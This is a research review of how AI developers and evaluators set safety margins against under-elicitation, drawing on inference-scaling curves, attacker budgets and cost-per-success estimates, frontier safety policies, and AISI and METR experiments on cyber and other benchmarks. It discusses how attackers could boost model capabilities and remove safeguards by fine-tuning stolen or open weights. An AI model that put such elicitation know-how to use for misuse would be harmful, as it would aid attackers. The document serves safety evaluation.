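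The analysis also leaves out repeated attempts, which Ruiloba Portilla names as future work. This is a serious gap for a safety margin because extra attempts kept helping on HealthBench after longer runs had stopped helping. Data were also scarce, especially once the runs were divided by training compute, token use and release date, and the training-compute figures for most closed models are estimates.

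### Ceilings fitted to thousands of models

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough attempt to fit ceilings and then check them against later models. Zhang, Jin and colleagues estimated how well a model could be expected to perform after fine-tuning and other post-training, given the computation used for its initial training. They combined results for about 5,000 models from a public leaderboard with results for more than 2,000 that they evaluated themselves. Many of these were modified versions of the same few base models, so the spread of scores gives some idea of how much different developers had got out of the same starting point.

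For each benchmark, Zhang and colleagues estimated the 0.98 quantile, the score that 98% of models with a given amount of training compute do not exceed. They fitted it with an S-shaped curve:

q(C) = y₀ + L·σ(a + β·log10 C)

C is training compute and σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so the curve levels off at y₀ + L. The fit penalised errors for models above the curve 49 times as heavily as equal errors for models below it, which pushed the curve towards the best performers and away from the middle of the data, where an ordinary fit would run.

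Zhang and colleagues didn't use the highest score because a single odd result could determine it. One modified version of Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, scored 48% on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, while the next best version scored 8%. They suggest that isolated spikes like this can come from overfitting to the benchmark or from leaked test questions, though they did not investigate the cause.

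To see whether the ceilings lasted, they divided the leaderboard models into four periods ending in March 2025, fitted the curve to one period and tested it on the next. They also compared the leaderboard ceilings with the models they had evaluated themselves, some released as late as March 2026. The table gives the ceiling for a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, estimated from all periods together, and the results of the period-by-period test.

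| Benchmark | Main skill tested | Ceiling at 10^24 FLOP | Test on the next period |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | Varied reasoning | 70% | Stable |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% | Stable |
| MMLU-Pro | Broad knowledge | 56% | Stable |
| MUSR | Multi-step reasoning | 54% | Stable |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 83% | Too low in the earliest test |
| MATH level 5 | Competition mathematics | 54% | Too low, most clearly in the earliest test |

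"Stable" means that the share of later models at or below the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. This is a good record for a curve based only on training compute. The leaderboard ceilings also held for most of the newly evaluated models. The main exceptions were again in mathematics, where the models with the most training compute scored above the old curve.

A ceiling estimated for models of a given size can become useless within a few years. In a separate analysis by model size and date, Zhang and colleagues estimated that the attainable mathematics score for a model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest dates in their data. The attainable score on MMLU-Pro rose from 15% to 52%. These gains were not all made on one existing model, since some came from new base models, which can have the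 same number of parameters but much more training.

The tests were narrower than a safety evaluator would want. Zhang and colleagues checked later models only within the range of training compute that the earlier ones had covered, to avoid extrapolating. The curve's horizontal axis is training compute, so its flat part does not show where a particular model stops responding to elicitation. The ceiling is also designed so that 2% of models should exceed it. That is sensible for the intended use, helping a company decide how much to spend on training, but an attacker will look for the best version available.

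Mistakes are also easier to correct in budgeting than in safety. Zhang and colleagues say that a new kind of post-training could push scores above the old ceiling, and that the curve should then be refitted. A company can refit its budget curve next quarter, but a developer who has published a model's weights, the files that let anyone run and modify it, cannot withdraw them after discovering that the ceiling was too low.

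### A bound from well-trained tasks

Evaluators sometimes lack a good effort curve for the task that worries them, because the task is messy and success is hard to check. A participant in a 2025 online forum discussion proposed estimating the ceiling from the model's performance on comparable tasks it was trained for. Developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful results, to make models good at tasks such as coding, and that training should already have drawn out much of what the model can do on those tasks. An evaluator could therefore assume that better elicitation would raise the model's performance on the messy task to the same level.

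For example, if a model completes 70% of the coding tasks it was well trained on and 40% of equally demanding tasks in running a business, the bound on headroom in the business tasks would be 30 percentage points. The participant admitted that the exact transfer from one kind of task to another was not easy to work out, but thought evaluators could often find a conservative bound.

The discussion began with a post arguing that companies were building up untapped capabilities that their safety frameworks ignored. The participant who proposed the bound doubted that these untapped capabilities had grown since GPT-4. Another commenter pointed to METR, which had worked hard to improve scores on its own tests, but whose gains were small compared with those from waiting six months for developers to release better-trained models. That is some evidence that scaffolding alone could provide only limited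 gains on those tests, but it is weaker evidence about tasks that developers had not trained for.

A critic replied that a rough bound may be useful but "is not sufficient for high quality assurance", since the danger lies in what evaluators do not know to look for. The critic also suggested that elicitation methods might gradually stop working as models become more advanced, in which case performance on familiar tasks would understate ability too. Neither side offered data that would settle this. The objection seems right for a release decision that rests on the model's inability to cause serious harm. Such a decision requires evidence that performance on one kind of task limits performance on another, and the bound only assumes this. For estimating a typical model's headroom, the bound is more useful than a default that is the same for every model.

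The participant's case for reinforcement learning applied only to inference budgets similar to those used in training. The participant guessed that much larger budgets might give a model abilities that would otherwise arrive 6 to 12 months later, but at a somewhat impractical cost. Whether that cost is impractical depends on who is paying. The critic also objected that even if current spending is a sensible use of compute, that doesn't show that spending more would gain little.

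## The case for stopping at what an attacker could spend

An evaluator can also start from the attacker. The evaluator decides who might plausibly misuse the model, estimates how much that person or group could spend, and sizes the margin to cover the headroom up to that amount:

margin = S(B_attacker) − S(B_evaluation) + error allowance

The curve beyond B_attacker does not affect the result. Model A failed against an attacker with 100,000 times the evaluator's budget, but it would reach only 50% and pass if the attacker had 100 times the evaluator's budget.

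An evaluator who takes this approach doesn't have to decide whether returns ever saturate, and may not have to extrapolate either. If the attacker could spend only $1,000 on an attempt, the evaluator can probably afford to run a few attempts at that price and observe the results. The hard part is estimating the attacker's budget.

### Matching a motivated attacker

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe elicitation as finding the score that someone could probably reach with extra work "comparable to what a motivated bad actor would carry out". They need a stopping point like this because testers can always find some further improvement.

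Shah and colleagues also consider a stricter rule, under which testers would put in more effort than an attacker probably would. They call this "likely too conservative and not a good use of effort for improving safety". The objection is partly that people who spend another month raising a test score could have spent it on safeguards. But they don't claim to know the right amount of effort, which they say "remains an open question".

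The comparison between developer and attacker weights effort by its quality. A specialist who knows the model well may get more out of it in a day than a beginner would in a month, so a developer could match an amateur attacker with much less effort. A government with its own specialists would be harder to match, because its effort also counts for more.

Testers can also make up for lower effort by giving themselves advantages. When testing its safeguards, Google DeepMind may give the red team (the testers who play the attacker) full knowledge of them, or may weaken them. For capability tests, Shah and colleagues recommend using a model whose safeguards don't suppress its abilities. The testers then don't have to get around refusals, as a real attacker might.

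*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) shows how a developer might include an attacker's effort in a safety argument. It assumes a novice who benefits from a fixed number of answered queries per day, and sets that number at an upper bound to keep the argument conservative. A developer could instead let the number vary during the attempt, but would then need a more detailed account of how the attack would unfold. Either way, critics can see the assumption and say why they think it is too low.

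### The rising price of each gain

Toby Ord, the philosopher who wrote Forethought's essay on logarithmic charts, provides an economic reason for stopping at a finite budget. His point is that each equal gain on a log-linear curve multiplies the cost by the same factor, which for a gain of Δ points is:

10^(Δ/b)

If b is 10 and a score of 40% costs $10 per attempt, then 50% costs $100, 60% costs $1,000 and 90% costs $1 million. Going from 40% to 50% adds $90 per attempt, while going from 80% to 90% adds $900,000.

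Ord calls exponentially rising cost the signature of brute force, and notes that computer scientists often treat it as a sign that a problem is intractable. His example is the version of OpenAI's o3 that used the most computation on ARC Prize's puzzles. It cost about $3,000 per task at release, while an untrained person could have solved the same task for $3.

An attacker who can buy a working browser exploit for $1 million has little reason to spend $10 million getting a model to write one. The price of the cheapest alternative therefore roughly limits what a sensible attacker would spend on inference, however rich they are. There is no such limit when nobody sells what the attacker wants, such as help from the few specialists who could design a new pathogen.

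Rising costs provide less protection when the slope, b, is steeper. Ten more points cost ten times as much with b at 10, but only 3.6 times as much with b at 18. A better method can also change the slope. Ord's example is alpha-beta pruning, which lets a game-playing program skip moves that cannot affect its choice. It halves the exponent in the cost, so each tenfold increase in spending produces twice as much improvement. An attacker who found a comparable method for language models could get much further on the same budget.

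### A worked example in dollars

AISI's illustrative scores, which imply a slope of about 18 points per tenfold increase in budget, can also show what an attacker's money would buy. To convert tokens to dollars, assume that a 50-million-token attempt costs $10. This is a simplification, because $10 was the average cost of AISI's runs under that limit, and a run that used all 50 million tokens could cost more. If the straight line continued, the scores would be:

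| Spending per attempt | Tokens | Score on the extended line |
|---|---|---|
| $0.40 | 2 million | 5% |
| $10 | 50 million | 30% |
| $100 | 500 million | 48% |
| $1,000 | 5 billion | 66% |
| $10,000 | 50 billion | 84% |
| $80,000 | 400 billion | About 100% |
| $10 million | 50 trillion | 138% |

The last row is impossible, so a tester cannot keep adding 18 points for every factor of ten in spending up to the $10 million that Brown attributes to a state actor. Either the curve bends at some point, or the model solves every task in the test for about $80,000 each.

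For this model, the line crosses a 55% threshold at about $245 per attempt, which a student could afford. A developer could rightly argue that only governments could spend $10 million, but that wouldn't change the safety decision, because the model would already have failed against far poorer attackers. The evaluator could check the prediction by paying for some $245 attempts.

The attacker's budget matters more with other slopes. A model that starts at 30% at $10 per attempt and gains 10 points per tenfold increase in spending reaches 55% at about $3,200 per attempt. With a slope of five points, it reaches 55% at $1 million, and with a slope of two points, at about $32 trillion. The two-point model passes against any attacker. The five-point model passes against a small criminal group but fails against a well-funded state, so its result depends on which attacker the evaluator chooses.

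### Cost per success

An attacker usually cares less about the success rate than about what each success costs. This is the measure that Irregular proposed and that AISI and Irregular found falling and then rising as they gave models larger budgets. If every attempt uses its full budget, the formula is:

cost per success = B / p(B)

B is the spending per attempt and p(B) is the probability that the attempt succeeds.

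On the illustrative line, the cost per success also falls and then rises. At 1.5 million tokens, an attempt costs $0.30 and succeeds about 2.6% of the time, so each success costs about $12. The cost per success is lowest at 2.9 million tokens, at about $7.50, then rises to $33 at 50 million tokens and about $1,500 at 5 billion.

Each doubling of the budget doubles the cost of an attempt but adds only about 5.4 points to the success rate. Doubling lowers the expected cost per success when the success rate is 2%, because the rate more than triples, but raises it when the success rate is 30%, because the rate grows by less than a fifth. For a log-linear curve, the expected cost per success is lowest when the success rate equals b/ln 10, where b is the gain from a tenfold increase in budget. That is about 8% here.

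AISI suggests that evaluators look for the budget at which cost per success is lowest, to learn as much as they can about a model's capability without overspending. That budget is sensible for estimating the threat from criminals who don't care which targets they hit. Their expected number of successes is their total spending divided by the cost per success, so a low cost per success is worrying even if the model rarely succeeds on any one attempt.

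The cheapest point on the curve is a poor place to set the margin when a single success against a particular target would be disastrous. Some of AISI's tasks were solved only in runs of more than 10 million tokens, and repeating shorter runs might not have helped. An attacker who needed to solve one of those tasks would pay for the long run, so the margin has to extend well past the cheapest point, to the most the attacker could spend.

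### Why the budget is hard to fix

The attacker's budget can change after the evaluation. Ord uses Epoch AI's estimates that algorithms improve by a factor of about three per year and that the price of computation falls by a factor of about 1.4. Together, these changes cut the cost of a given result roughly fourfold per year, though Ord warns that both the current rate and the future rate are uncertain.

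Only part of this fall applies to a model that already exists. Algorithmic progress often comes as new models that achieve the same result with less computation, and those models need their own evaluations. If only the 1.4-fold annual fall in the price of computation applies, a fixed budget buys about 2.7 times as many tokens after three years, which is worth eight points when b is 18. If the full fourfold fall applies, it buys 64 times as many, worth about 33 points. The true figure is probably between the two, since better scaffolds and faster software can make an old model cheaper to use. A developer that bases a margin on today's prices therefore needs to set a date for recalculating it.

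#### Stolen and open weights

A company that sells access to its model can limit attackers regardless of their budget by restricting how fast they send queries, watching for suspicious use and closing accounts. These limits disappear if someone steals the weights or the company publishes them. Shah and colleagues note that fine-tuning can then easily remove the model's safeguards.

In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Ord points out that someone who steals a model's weights would still have to pay for inference, which would be most of the cost of using the model on a large scale. So in this case an evaluator can still assume a spending limit, but can't assume rate limits or monitoring, and has to include fine-tuning among the attacker's methods.

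Ord also argued that money alone might not be enough. When he wrote, many techniques for using more inference stopped improving results at some point, however much computation was added, and getting past that point took scientists and engineers a lot of research time. An attacker with a huge token budget but no researchers might have wasted most of it. This is a good reason to count expert time separately from money, but a weak reason to expect a lasting limit. Ord noted that AI companies were improving these techniques very quickly, and once somebody publishes a better scaffold, an attacker can use it without repeating the research.

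Princeton CITP researchers upgraded a cyberattack agent for $36 using fairly simple methods. They retried tasks, allowed more rounds of interaction, revised prompts after failures, fine-tuned the agent on its own successful runs and let it revise its overall workflow. Attackers can make improvements like these on their own because it is usually clear whether a hacking attempt has worked.

An attacker pays for a better prompt or a fine-tuned model once and can then use it in every attack. An evaluator who estimates only the spending per attempt will miss this. A more complete budget is:

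total cost = F + n·c

F is the one-off cost of improving the agent, n is the number of attempts and c is the cost of each attempt. Spending a small amount on improving the agent can be worth more than greatly increasing the spending on each attempt. The Princeton researchers draw curves showing the best configuration they found for each compute budget. These curves are closer to what a safety margin has to cover than a curve for one fixed agent. The researchers also suggest that the cost of a harmful modification could matter in American negligence law, which considers whether a risk was foreseeable.

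An attacker's F may even be zero if someone else has already done the elicitation work. Shah and colleagues worry that someone may discover a new technique after a model's release, revealing that its safeguards were insufficient. For a widely available model, the relevant elicitation effort could therefore be the public's combined effort, which may exceed any single attacker's budget.

#### Different attackers

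A model has many possible attackers, and the richest isn't always the one to worry about most. A state with its own hackers may gain less from a model than an amateur who could do nothing without it. An evaluator can handle this by setting a threshold T and a budget B for each type of attacker i and requiring:

S(B_i) < T_i for every i

The number of attackers matters too. Suppose 10,000 people each make one $10 attempt against a different target, using the illustrative model that succeeds 30% of the time. About 3,000 would succeed, even though nobody spent more than an ordinary evaluator would. Evaluators who use the attacker-budget approach can miss this kind of harm if they check only whether the richest attacker could cross the threshold.

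Finally, evaluators have to guess the attacker's budget. "Millions of dollars" might mean $1 million or $9 million. That difference changes the margin by about 17 points if the slope is 18 points per tenfold increase in spending, but by less than two points if the slope is two. A rough guess is therefore good enough if the measured curve is nearly flat, but evaluators need a much better estimate if it is still steep. So the attacker-budget approach still depends on the shape of the curve, at least up to that budget.

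### What current rules and policies require

The EU's AI Act places legal obligations on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. A company can demonstrate compliance by signing the Act's Code of Practice, which requires it to give the EU AI Office a framework for managing those risks (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*).

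The Code's safety and security chapter, published in July 2025, comes close to the attacker-budget view. It calls for companies to match the elicitation that relevant misuse actors could realistically carry out. It also calls for a safety margin when companies judge whether a risk is acceptable. The margin should cover uncertainties including under-elicitation, but each company decides how large it is.

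#### Google DeepMind

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April 2026 and was still the newest edition in late September, according to Rijo's *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (2026). Google writes that its evaluators "seek to apply appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations" to assess the "systems that will likely be produced with the model", given the threats Google has identified. The word "likely" makes this a standard of realistic effort, as in Shah and colleagues' paper.

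Google also acknowledges that "other actors may put significantly more effort into eliciting capabilities" than it puts into assessing risk, and concludes that its evaluations need to be conservative. This is compatible with Shah and colleagues' objection to outspending attackers, because Google can spend less than the attacker and compensate with a stricter test. But Google doesn't say how much stricter the test should be.

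Google sees no need for this allowance when the risk is that a model speeds up AI research and development. It doesn't expect any other group to put significantly more effort into that work than it does, so it may use its own speedup as evidence of what a model can do. If the developer is the biggest spender, B_attacker is no larger than B_evaluation and there is no headroom to estimate. The same reasoning wouldn't work for cyberattacks or biological attacks, since Google isn't trying to carry those out.

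The framework's "safety buffer" covers progress between assessments, not elicitation. Google sets an alert threshold "marginally earlier" than each of its critical capability levels, and may move the threshold if it concludes that a model's capabilities are still far from the critical level and the risks remain acceptable.

Google builds an assumption about the attacker's means into some of its critical levels. The level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons concerns help for "low to medium resourced actors", so an evaluator can reasonably test for it on a modest budget. The level for cyberattacks has no such limit, and Google accepts that states might want a model that reached it. Even so, the security it recommends for that model's weights mainly addresses insiders and well-resourced attackers who are not states. Google considers stronger security probably not worth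 the harm to innovation, because defenders could adapt if someone stole the model. If the recommended security would not stop a state, a safety margin for cyberattacks that assumes an attacker of ordinary means leaves out one of the actors most able to obtain and run the weights.

#### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July. It defines its thresholds partly by who would be using the model, so the budget an evaluator should assume depends on the threat:

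- For known types of chemical and biological weapons, the user is a person or group with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree.
- For new types of these weapons, the user is a well-resourced team. Anthropic's example is a program "with millions of dollars available" and support from people with recent doctorates from leading universities.
- For models that could automate large amounts of research, Anthropic recommends that developers show that no users, including those backed by "top-tier states", would become much more likely to cause a catastrophe.

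Anthropic explains the second example by saying that it is focusing on teams "that would be realistic for real-world threat actors". This is almost exactly the attacker-budget view, and it comes with a rough budget. But that budget covers the whole weapons program, and Anthropic doesn't say how much of it would go toward running the model.

The policy helps less with the other half of the calculation. Anthropic's 2023 rule had a numerical buffer, but the company now says it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It asks instead for strong arguments that the risk is low. This lets evaluators adapt to new evidence, but an outsider can't calculate in advance what score would be too high. Anthropic also says it cannot commit to unilaterally following its industry-wide recommendations.

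OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework also takes a realistic attacker as its standard. It describes its evaluations as an attempt to approximate what the adversary in its threat model could get out of the AI model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 companies and lists seven that address capability elicitation: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42, Microsoft and Amazon.

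#### How specific the policies are

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether a company has justified its claim that its elicitation matches what potential threat actors would do. Stelling and colleagues also argue that capability thresholds should include safety margins, because dangerous capabilities could appear unexpectedly.

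The scores were low, ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median was 17% in risk analysis and evaluation, the part that covers thresholds. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion in that part would have scored only 39%, the lowest such figure for any of the four parts.

Much of the problem was wording. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition. Nobody can tell whether a margin is large enough without knowing where the threshold lies. Stelling and colleagues also found that companies often used phrases such as "as appropriate" for significant decisions, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept its commitments.

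The scores reflect what companies had put in writing, and actual practice may be better. They also predate the current Google and Anthropic texts. But Google's commitment to apply "appropriate" inference compute has the same weakness, since it would be hard to show that any particular budget broke it. Vague wording may now have legal consequences. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, and Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what would count as a violation.

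Developers could make more precise commitments. *Safety case template for frontier AI* recommends that they document how they elicited a model's capabilities and submit the report, with transcripts of individual runs, for independent review. A reviewer with those records could work out what the testers spent on each attempt and on improving the agent. To judge whether the testers spent enough, the reviewer would also need the developer's estimate of what the attacker could spend on the same things, and the date that estimate expires.

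## Where returns have flattened and where they have not

All three ways of setting a margin depend on the shape of the effort curve, at least up to the attacker's budget. McFadyen and colleagues made the broadest comparison of such curves in a June 2026 study, applying nearly the same rules to subjects as different as medicine and hacking.

They tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on tasks from five benchmarks, with ten runs per model on each task. In five of those runs, the model was told after each submission whether its answer was right or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned. In the other five, it received only an acknowledgement. The researchers then added earlier AISI results from two cyber tests. One has 71 short tasks in which a model must break into a system to find a hidden string of text, called a flag. The other is *The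 Last Ones*, the simulated corporate network, which takes 32 steps to complete. For these tests, AISI had made five runs per task, always with feedback. The combined study covers 12 models, but only two took all seven tests.

Token limits ranged from 5 million per run on Humanity's Last Exam to 100 million on *The Last Ones*. In the main experiment, a model could submit up to 999 answers in one run. A correct answer counted even if the model later submitted a different one, which overstates the ability of a model that can't identify which of its answers is right. Counting only the first or last submission in the runs without feedback lowered success rates on most benchmarks.

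### Gains beyond the usual budgets

For each of the five main benchmarks, McFadyen and colleagues worked out evaluators' usual token limit and measured how much the models gained beyond it. In two of the benchmarks, models work with software, carrying out command-line tasks in TerminalBench and changing real programs in SWE-Bench Pro. The last column of the table shows each gain divided by the base-10 logarithm of the increase in budget, which puts the gains on a common scale.

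| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget tested | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

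The evidence that returns have levelled off is better for SWE-Bench Pro than for TerminalBench. Both show small gains, and McFadyen and colleagues describe both as having little headroom beyond the usual budgets. But the TerminalBench budget rose by only about a third. Its gain per tenfold increase is close to FrontierMath's, although a figure based on such a small step is very uncertain. SWE-Bench Pro gained much less from a larger step.

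The usual budgets are approximate too. The two software benchmarks normally limit time or turns, and the researchers used their own runs to convert those limits into tokens. The published limits for Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench count only the tokens a model writes, while the study's totals also include those it reads.

Gains vary widely between models. On FrontierMath the average gain was 11.7 points, with a spread of plus or minus 11.0, and on Humanity's Last Exam the spread was 10.4. A developer who used the average slope for a particular model could set a margin twice as large as necessary, or much too small.

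### Curves that were still rising

Under McFadyen and colleagues' rule that growth of less than one point per tenfold increase is weak, the curves divide as follows.

| Benchmark | Token limit | Models still rising at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Short cyber tasks | 50 million | All ten |
| TerminalBench | 10 million | All six |
| *The Last Ones* | 100 million | Three of five |
| FrontierMath | 10 million | Most of the newer models, but not the two oldest |
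| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | One of six without feedback, two of six with it |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and, depending on feedback, Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6 |
| HealthBench | 10 million | None of six |

Whether a curve counts as flat or rising sometimes depends on one or two runs. On SWE-Bench Pro, each model made 500 runs with feedback and 500 without. One extra success between 15 million and 30 million tokens adds 0.2 percentage points, or about 0.7 per tenfold increase in tokens, which counts as flat, while two add about 1.3 per tenfold increase, which counts as rising. This may be why the SWE-Bench Pro results show no clear pattern. McFadyen and colleagues think the GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 curves would probably flatten soon after the limit. On FrontierMath, with 12 problems and 60 runs in each condition, a single late success makes a curve count as rising steeply.

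The short cyber tasks provide the most consistent evidence of continuing returns. All ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, in line with the joint study by AISI and Irregular. Newer models also had steeper slopes, almost without exception. This trend was weaker on FrontierMath and TerminalBench, and slight or absent on the other three benchmarks compared. A cyber margin estimated from last year's model will therefore probably be too low.

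Newer models improved mainly by solving harder tasks and solving them more consistently. They also used fewer tokens on four of the six benchmarks where the researchers could compare token use. But AISI reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

#### Mythos Preview on the long cyber range

Two Anthropic models levelled off on *The Last Ones*, and McFadyen and colleagues think the reasons were probably opposite. Sonnet 4.5 seems to have lacked the ability to get further, while the much stronger Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps on average.

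The second result seems to conflict with other evidence from AISI. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on this range and one other. Performance rose with the logarithm of the token budget and did not plateau. Increasing the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that performance on the ranges would likely keep improving beyond 100 million tokens, especially for recent models.

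The curve probably flattened partly because Mythos Preview was running out of steps to complete. In AISI's tests, the version that McFadyen and colleagues studied completed the whole range in six of ten attempts, and an attempt that reaches the end cannot score any higher. For that model, the flat curve therefore reflects the length of the test as well as the limits of its ability. The four unfinished attempts are better evidence of a real plateau, because they fell short even with up to 100 million tokens.

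An attacker whose attempt stalls could start again. If each attempt independently has a 60% chance of success, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is 94%. A developer who took the flat curve as the limit on what an attacker could achieve would overlook the gain from repeated attempts.

### Runs that ended before the money ran out

Most of the runs behind these curves ended before reaching their token limits. McFadyen and colleagues stopped a run when a separate model judged that at least three consecutive submissions amounted to the same answer. This rule ended between 92% and 100% of the runs without feedback on FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench. In some of those runs, the model had already found the right answer and was repeating it. On TerminalBench, about a third of the runs reached their token limits.

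Raising the limit on HealthBench from 10 million tokens to 100 million would therefore have changed almost nothing, because the models had stopped long before the limit. This is still useful evidence about a careless attacker who leaves a model running with a large budget, but weaker evidence about one who notices the repetition and changes the prompt or starts a new run.

Comparing one long run with ten shorter ones on the same total budget helps show which plateaus would persist after a fresh start. The ten runs did much better on HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam, so those plateaus are largely limited to single long runs. On SWE-Bench Pro, splitting the budget raised the success rate only from 67% to 70%. Longer runs did not help much there either, which makes it the most convincing plateau in the study, at least for this scaffold. On TerminalBench, the rate rose from 66% to 72%.

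The newest models gained least from fresh starts, because they made better use of a single long run. As models improve, an evaluator may therefore learn more from extending a few runs than from adding many short ones.

### Whether the model can check its work

AISI attributes these differences largely to whether a model can check its own work, which is easier with an exploit than with medical advice. Two papers from 2024 had already separated finding a right answer from recognising it. *Large Language Monkeys* had models attempt the same problems many times and measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt. Coverage kept rising across four orders of magnitude in the number of attempts, often roughly in a straight line on a logarithmic axis. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of software problems, one model's coverage rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, or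 about 17 points per tenfold increase in attempts. Tests can identify a working program automatically, so the extra coverage was a real gain in performance.

On tasks with no automatic way to check answers, the usual methods of choosing among attempts, majority voting and reward models (separate models trained to score answers), stopped improving after several hundred attempts. Further attempts made it more likely that at least one was correct, but neither method could reliably identify it.

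*Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves that returns from majority voting plateau. As the number of samples grows, accuracy converges to a limit that depends only on how often the model produces each answer. If a model gives the correct answer to a question 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, the wrong answer becomes almost certain to win as more samples are added.

A scoring model can raise the limit. Suppose the correct answer appears in 30% of samples and scores 0.8, while the wrong one appears in 40% and scores 0.5. The correct answer then averages 0.24 points per sample and the wrong one 0.20, so the attacker picks the correct answer. The model being tested hasn't changed, but the attacker has a better way of choosing among its answers.

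#### What feedback changed

McFadyen and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by comparing runs of the same tasks with and without feedback. The table shows how many points the models gained between their first submission and their best resubmission.

| Benchmark | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback | Clear effect on eventual success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 | Yes |
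| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | Yes |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 | No |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 | No |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 | No |

Humanity's Last Exam fits the explanation best. The models had no tools on it and couldn't easily test an answer, so being told it was wrong prompted them to keep looking. On FrontierMath and TerminalBench, they could already run code and inspect the results, which may be why outside feedback added little.

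HealthBench fits less well, because models learned their score after every submission, yet this had no clear effect on how often they eventually succeeded. They may have lacked the necessary medical knowledge, in which case checking would not have helped. The scores were also noisy. The grader was an older and cheaper model, and its scores typically differed from those of two stronger models by about 0.24 on a scale where full marks are 1. The experiment can't show whether better feedback would have produced larger gains.

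On SWE-Bench Pro, models can run their code, and feedback helped them, but their scores still barely rose beyond 16 million tokens. So being able to check a result does not guarantee continuing returns. A model also has to produce new ideas to check, and on this benchmark the models mostly stopped producing them within a few submissions.

For safety margins, the main gap in this evidence is that both cyber tests always provided feedback. It is plausible that returns continue in cyber because hacking gives clear feedback, but this claim rests on comparing cyber tasks with tasks in other subjects, which differ in many ways besides feedback. Real attackers can get worse feedback than the tests provide. An intruder can usually tell whether a password worked, but may not know whether a defender has noticed.

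### Longer tasks need more tokens

AISI's other explanation, the power law linking human task time to tokens, suggests a way to predict where a curve should flatten.

On *The Last Ones*, 30 million tokens corresponded to about 20 hours of expert work, or 1.5 million tokens per hour. If token use rose in proportion to human time, the longest task in AISI's suite of short cyber tasks, which takes a human 12 hours, would need about 18 million tokens. The suite's curves should then have flattened well before 50 million tokens, but all ten were still rising at that point.

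One reason is that AISI based the relation on the fewest tokens that any model needed for each task. Most successful runs used more, so a single model's curve can keep rising past the point where the relation suggests it should stop. Human time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. According to AISI, Mythos Preview solved all six of the suite's longest tasks on every attempt with only 2.5 million tokens. If both analyses used the same tasks, its late successes at budgets near 50 million tokens must have come from tasks that experts finish more quickly.

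AISI's figures are also inconsistent. AISI gives the power as roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes 60 times as long should need between 18 and 60 times as many tokens. But it also says that a one-minute task needs thousands of tokens and an hour-long task needs millions, which suggests about a thousandfold increase and a power near 1.7. The token counts may be only rough, since AISI has not yet published the full analysis.

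The difference grows with longer tasks. For a task of 160 hours, about a month of work, the fitted range starting from *The Last Ones* gives 130 million to 240 million tokens, while a power of 1.7 gives about a billion. A billion tokens would cost about $1,200 at the highest price in AISI's earlier cyber runs, so an ordinary attacker could afford a month-long task under either version if the relation held that far.

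AISI reports some evidence from work of that length. On Epoch AI's MirrorCode benchmark, in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, a recent model used up to a billion tokens and made progress that earlier models could not, on work that would have taken a human engineer weeks. AISI has tested the general relation only on cyber and software tasks, and expects it may change as models learn to use fewer tokens.

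### Runs costing hundreds or thousands of dollars

Most of these experiments cost far less than the budgets that worry people such as Brown. In a July study, METR (2026) spent more, up to $10,000 per run over five days. It asked six models to improve an entry in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the shortest time. The graphics processors on which the models tested their ideas accounted for 70% to 90% of spending in most runs.

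GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 found little or nothing and levelled off early. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 kept improving roughly with the logarithm of spending, into the thousands of dollars. All five models could check their work by timing it, so this result also suggests that checking helps only models that can produce ideas worth testing.

The study shows that a curve can rise when nothing has improved. Training times vary a little by chance, so a model that tries hundreds of versions of a program and keeps the fastest will appear to make progress. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 both appeared to improve this way, but the gains disappeared when METR timed their final programs again. Evaluators who plot the best score so far on a noisy test can therefore overestimate the room for improvement.

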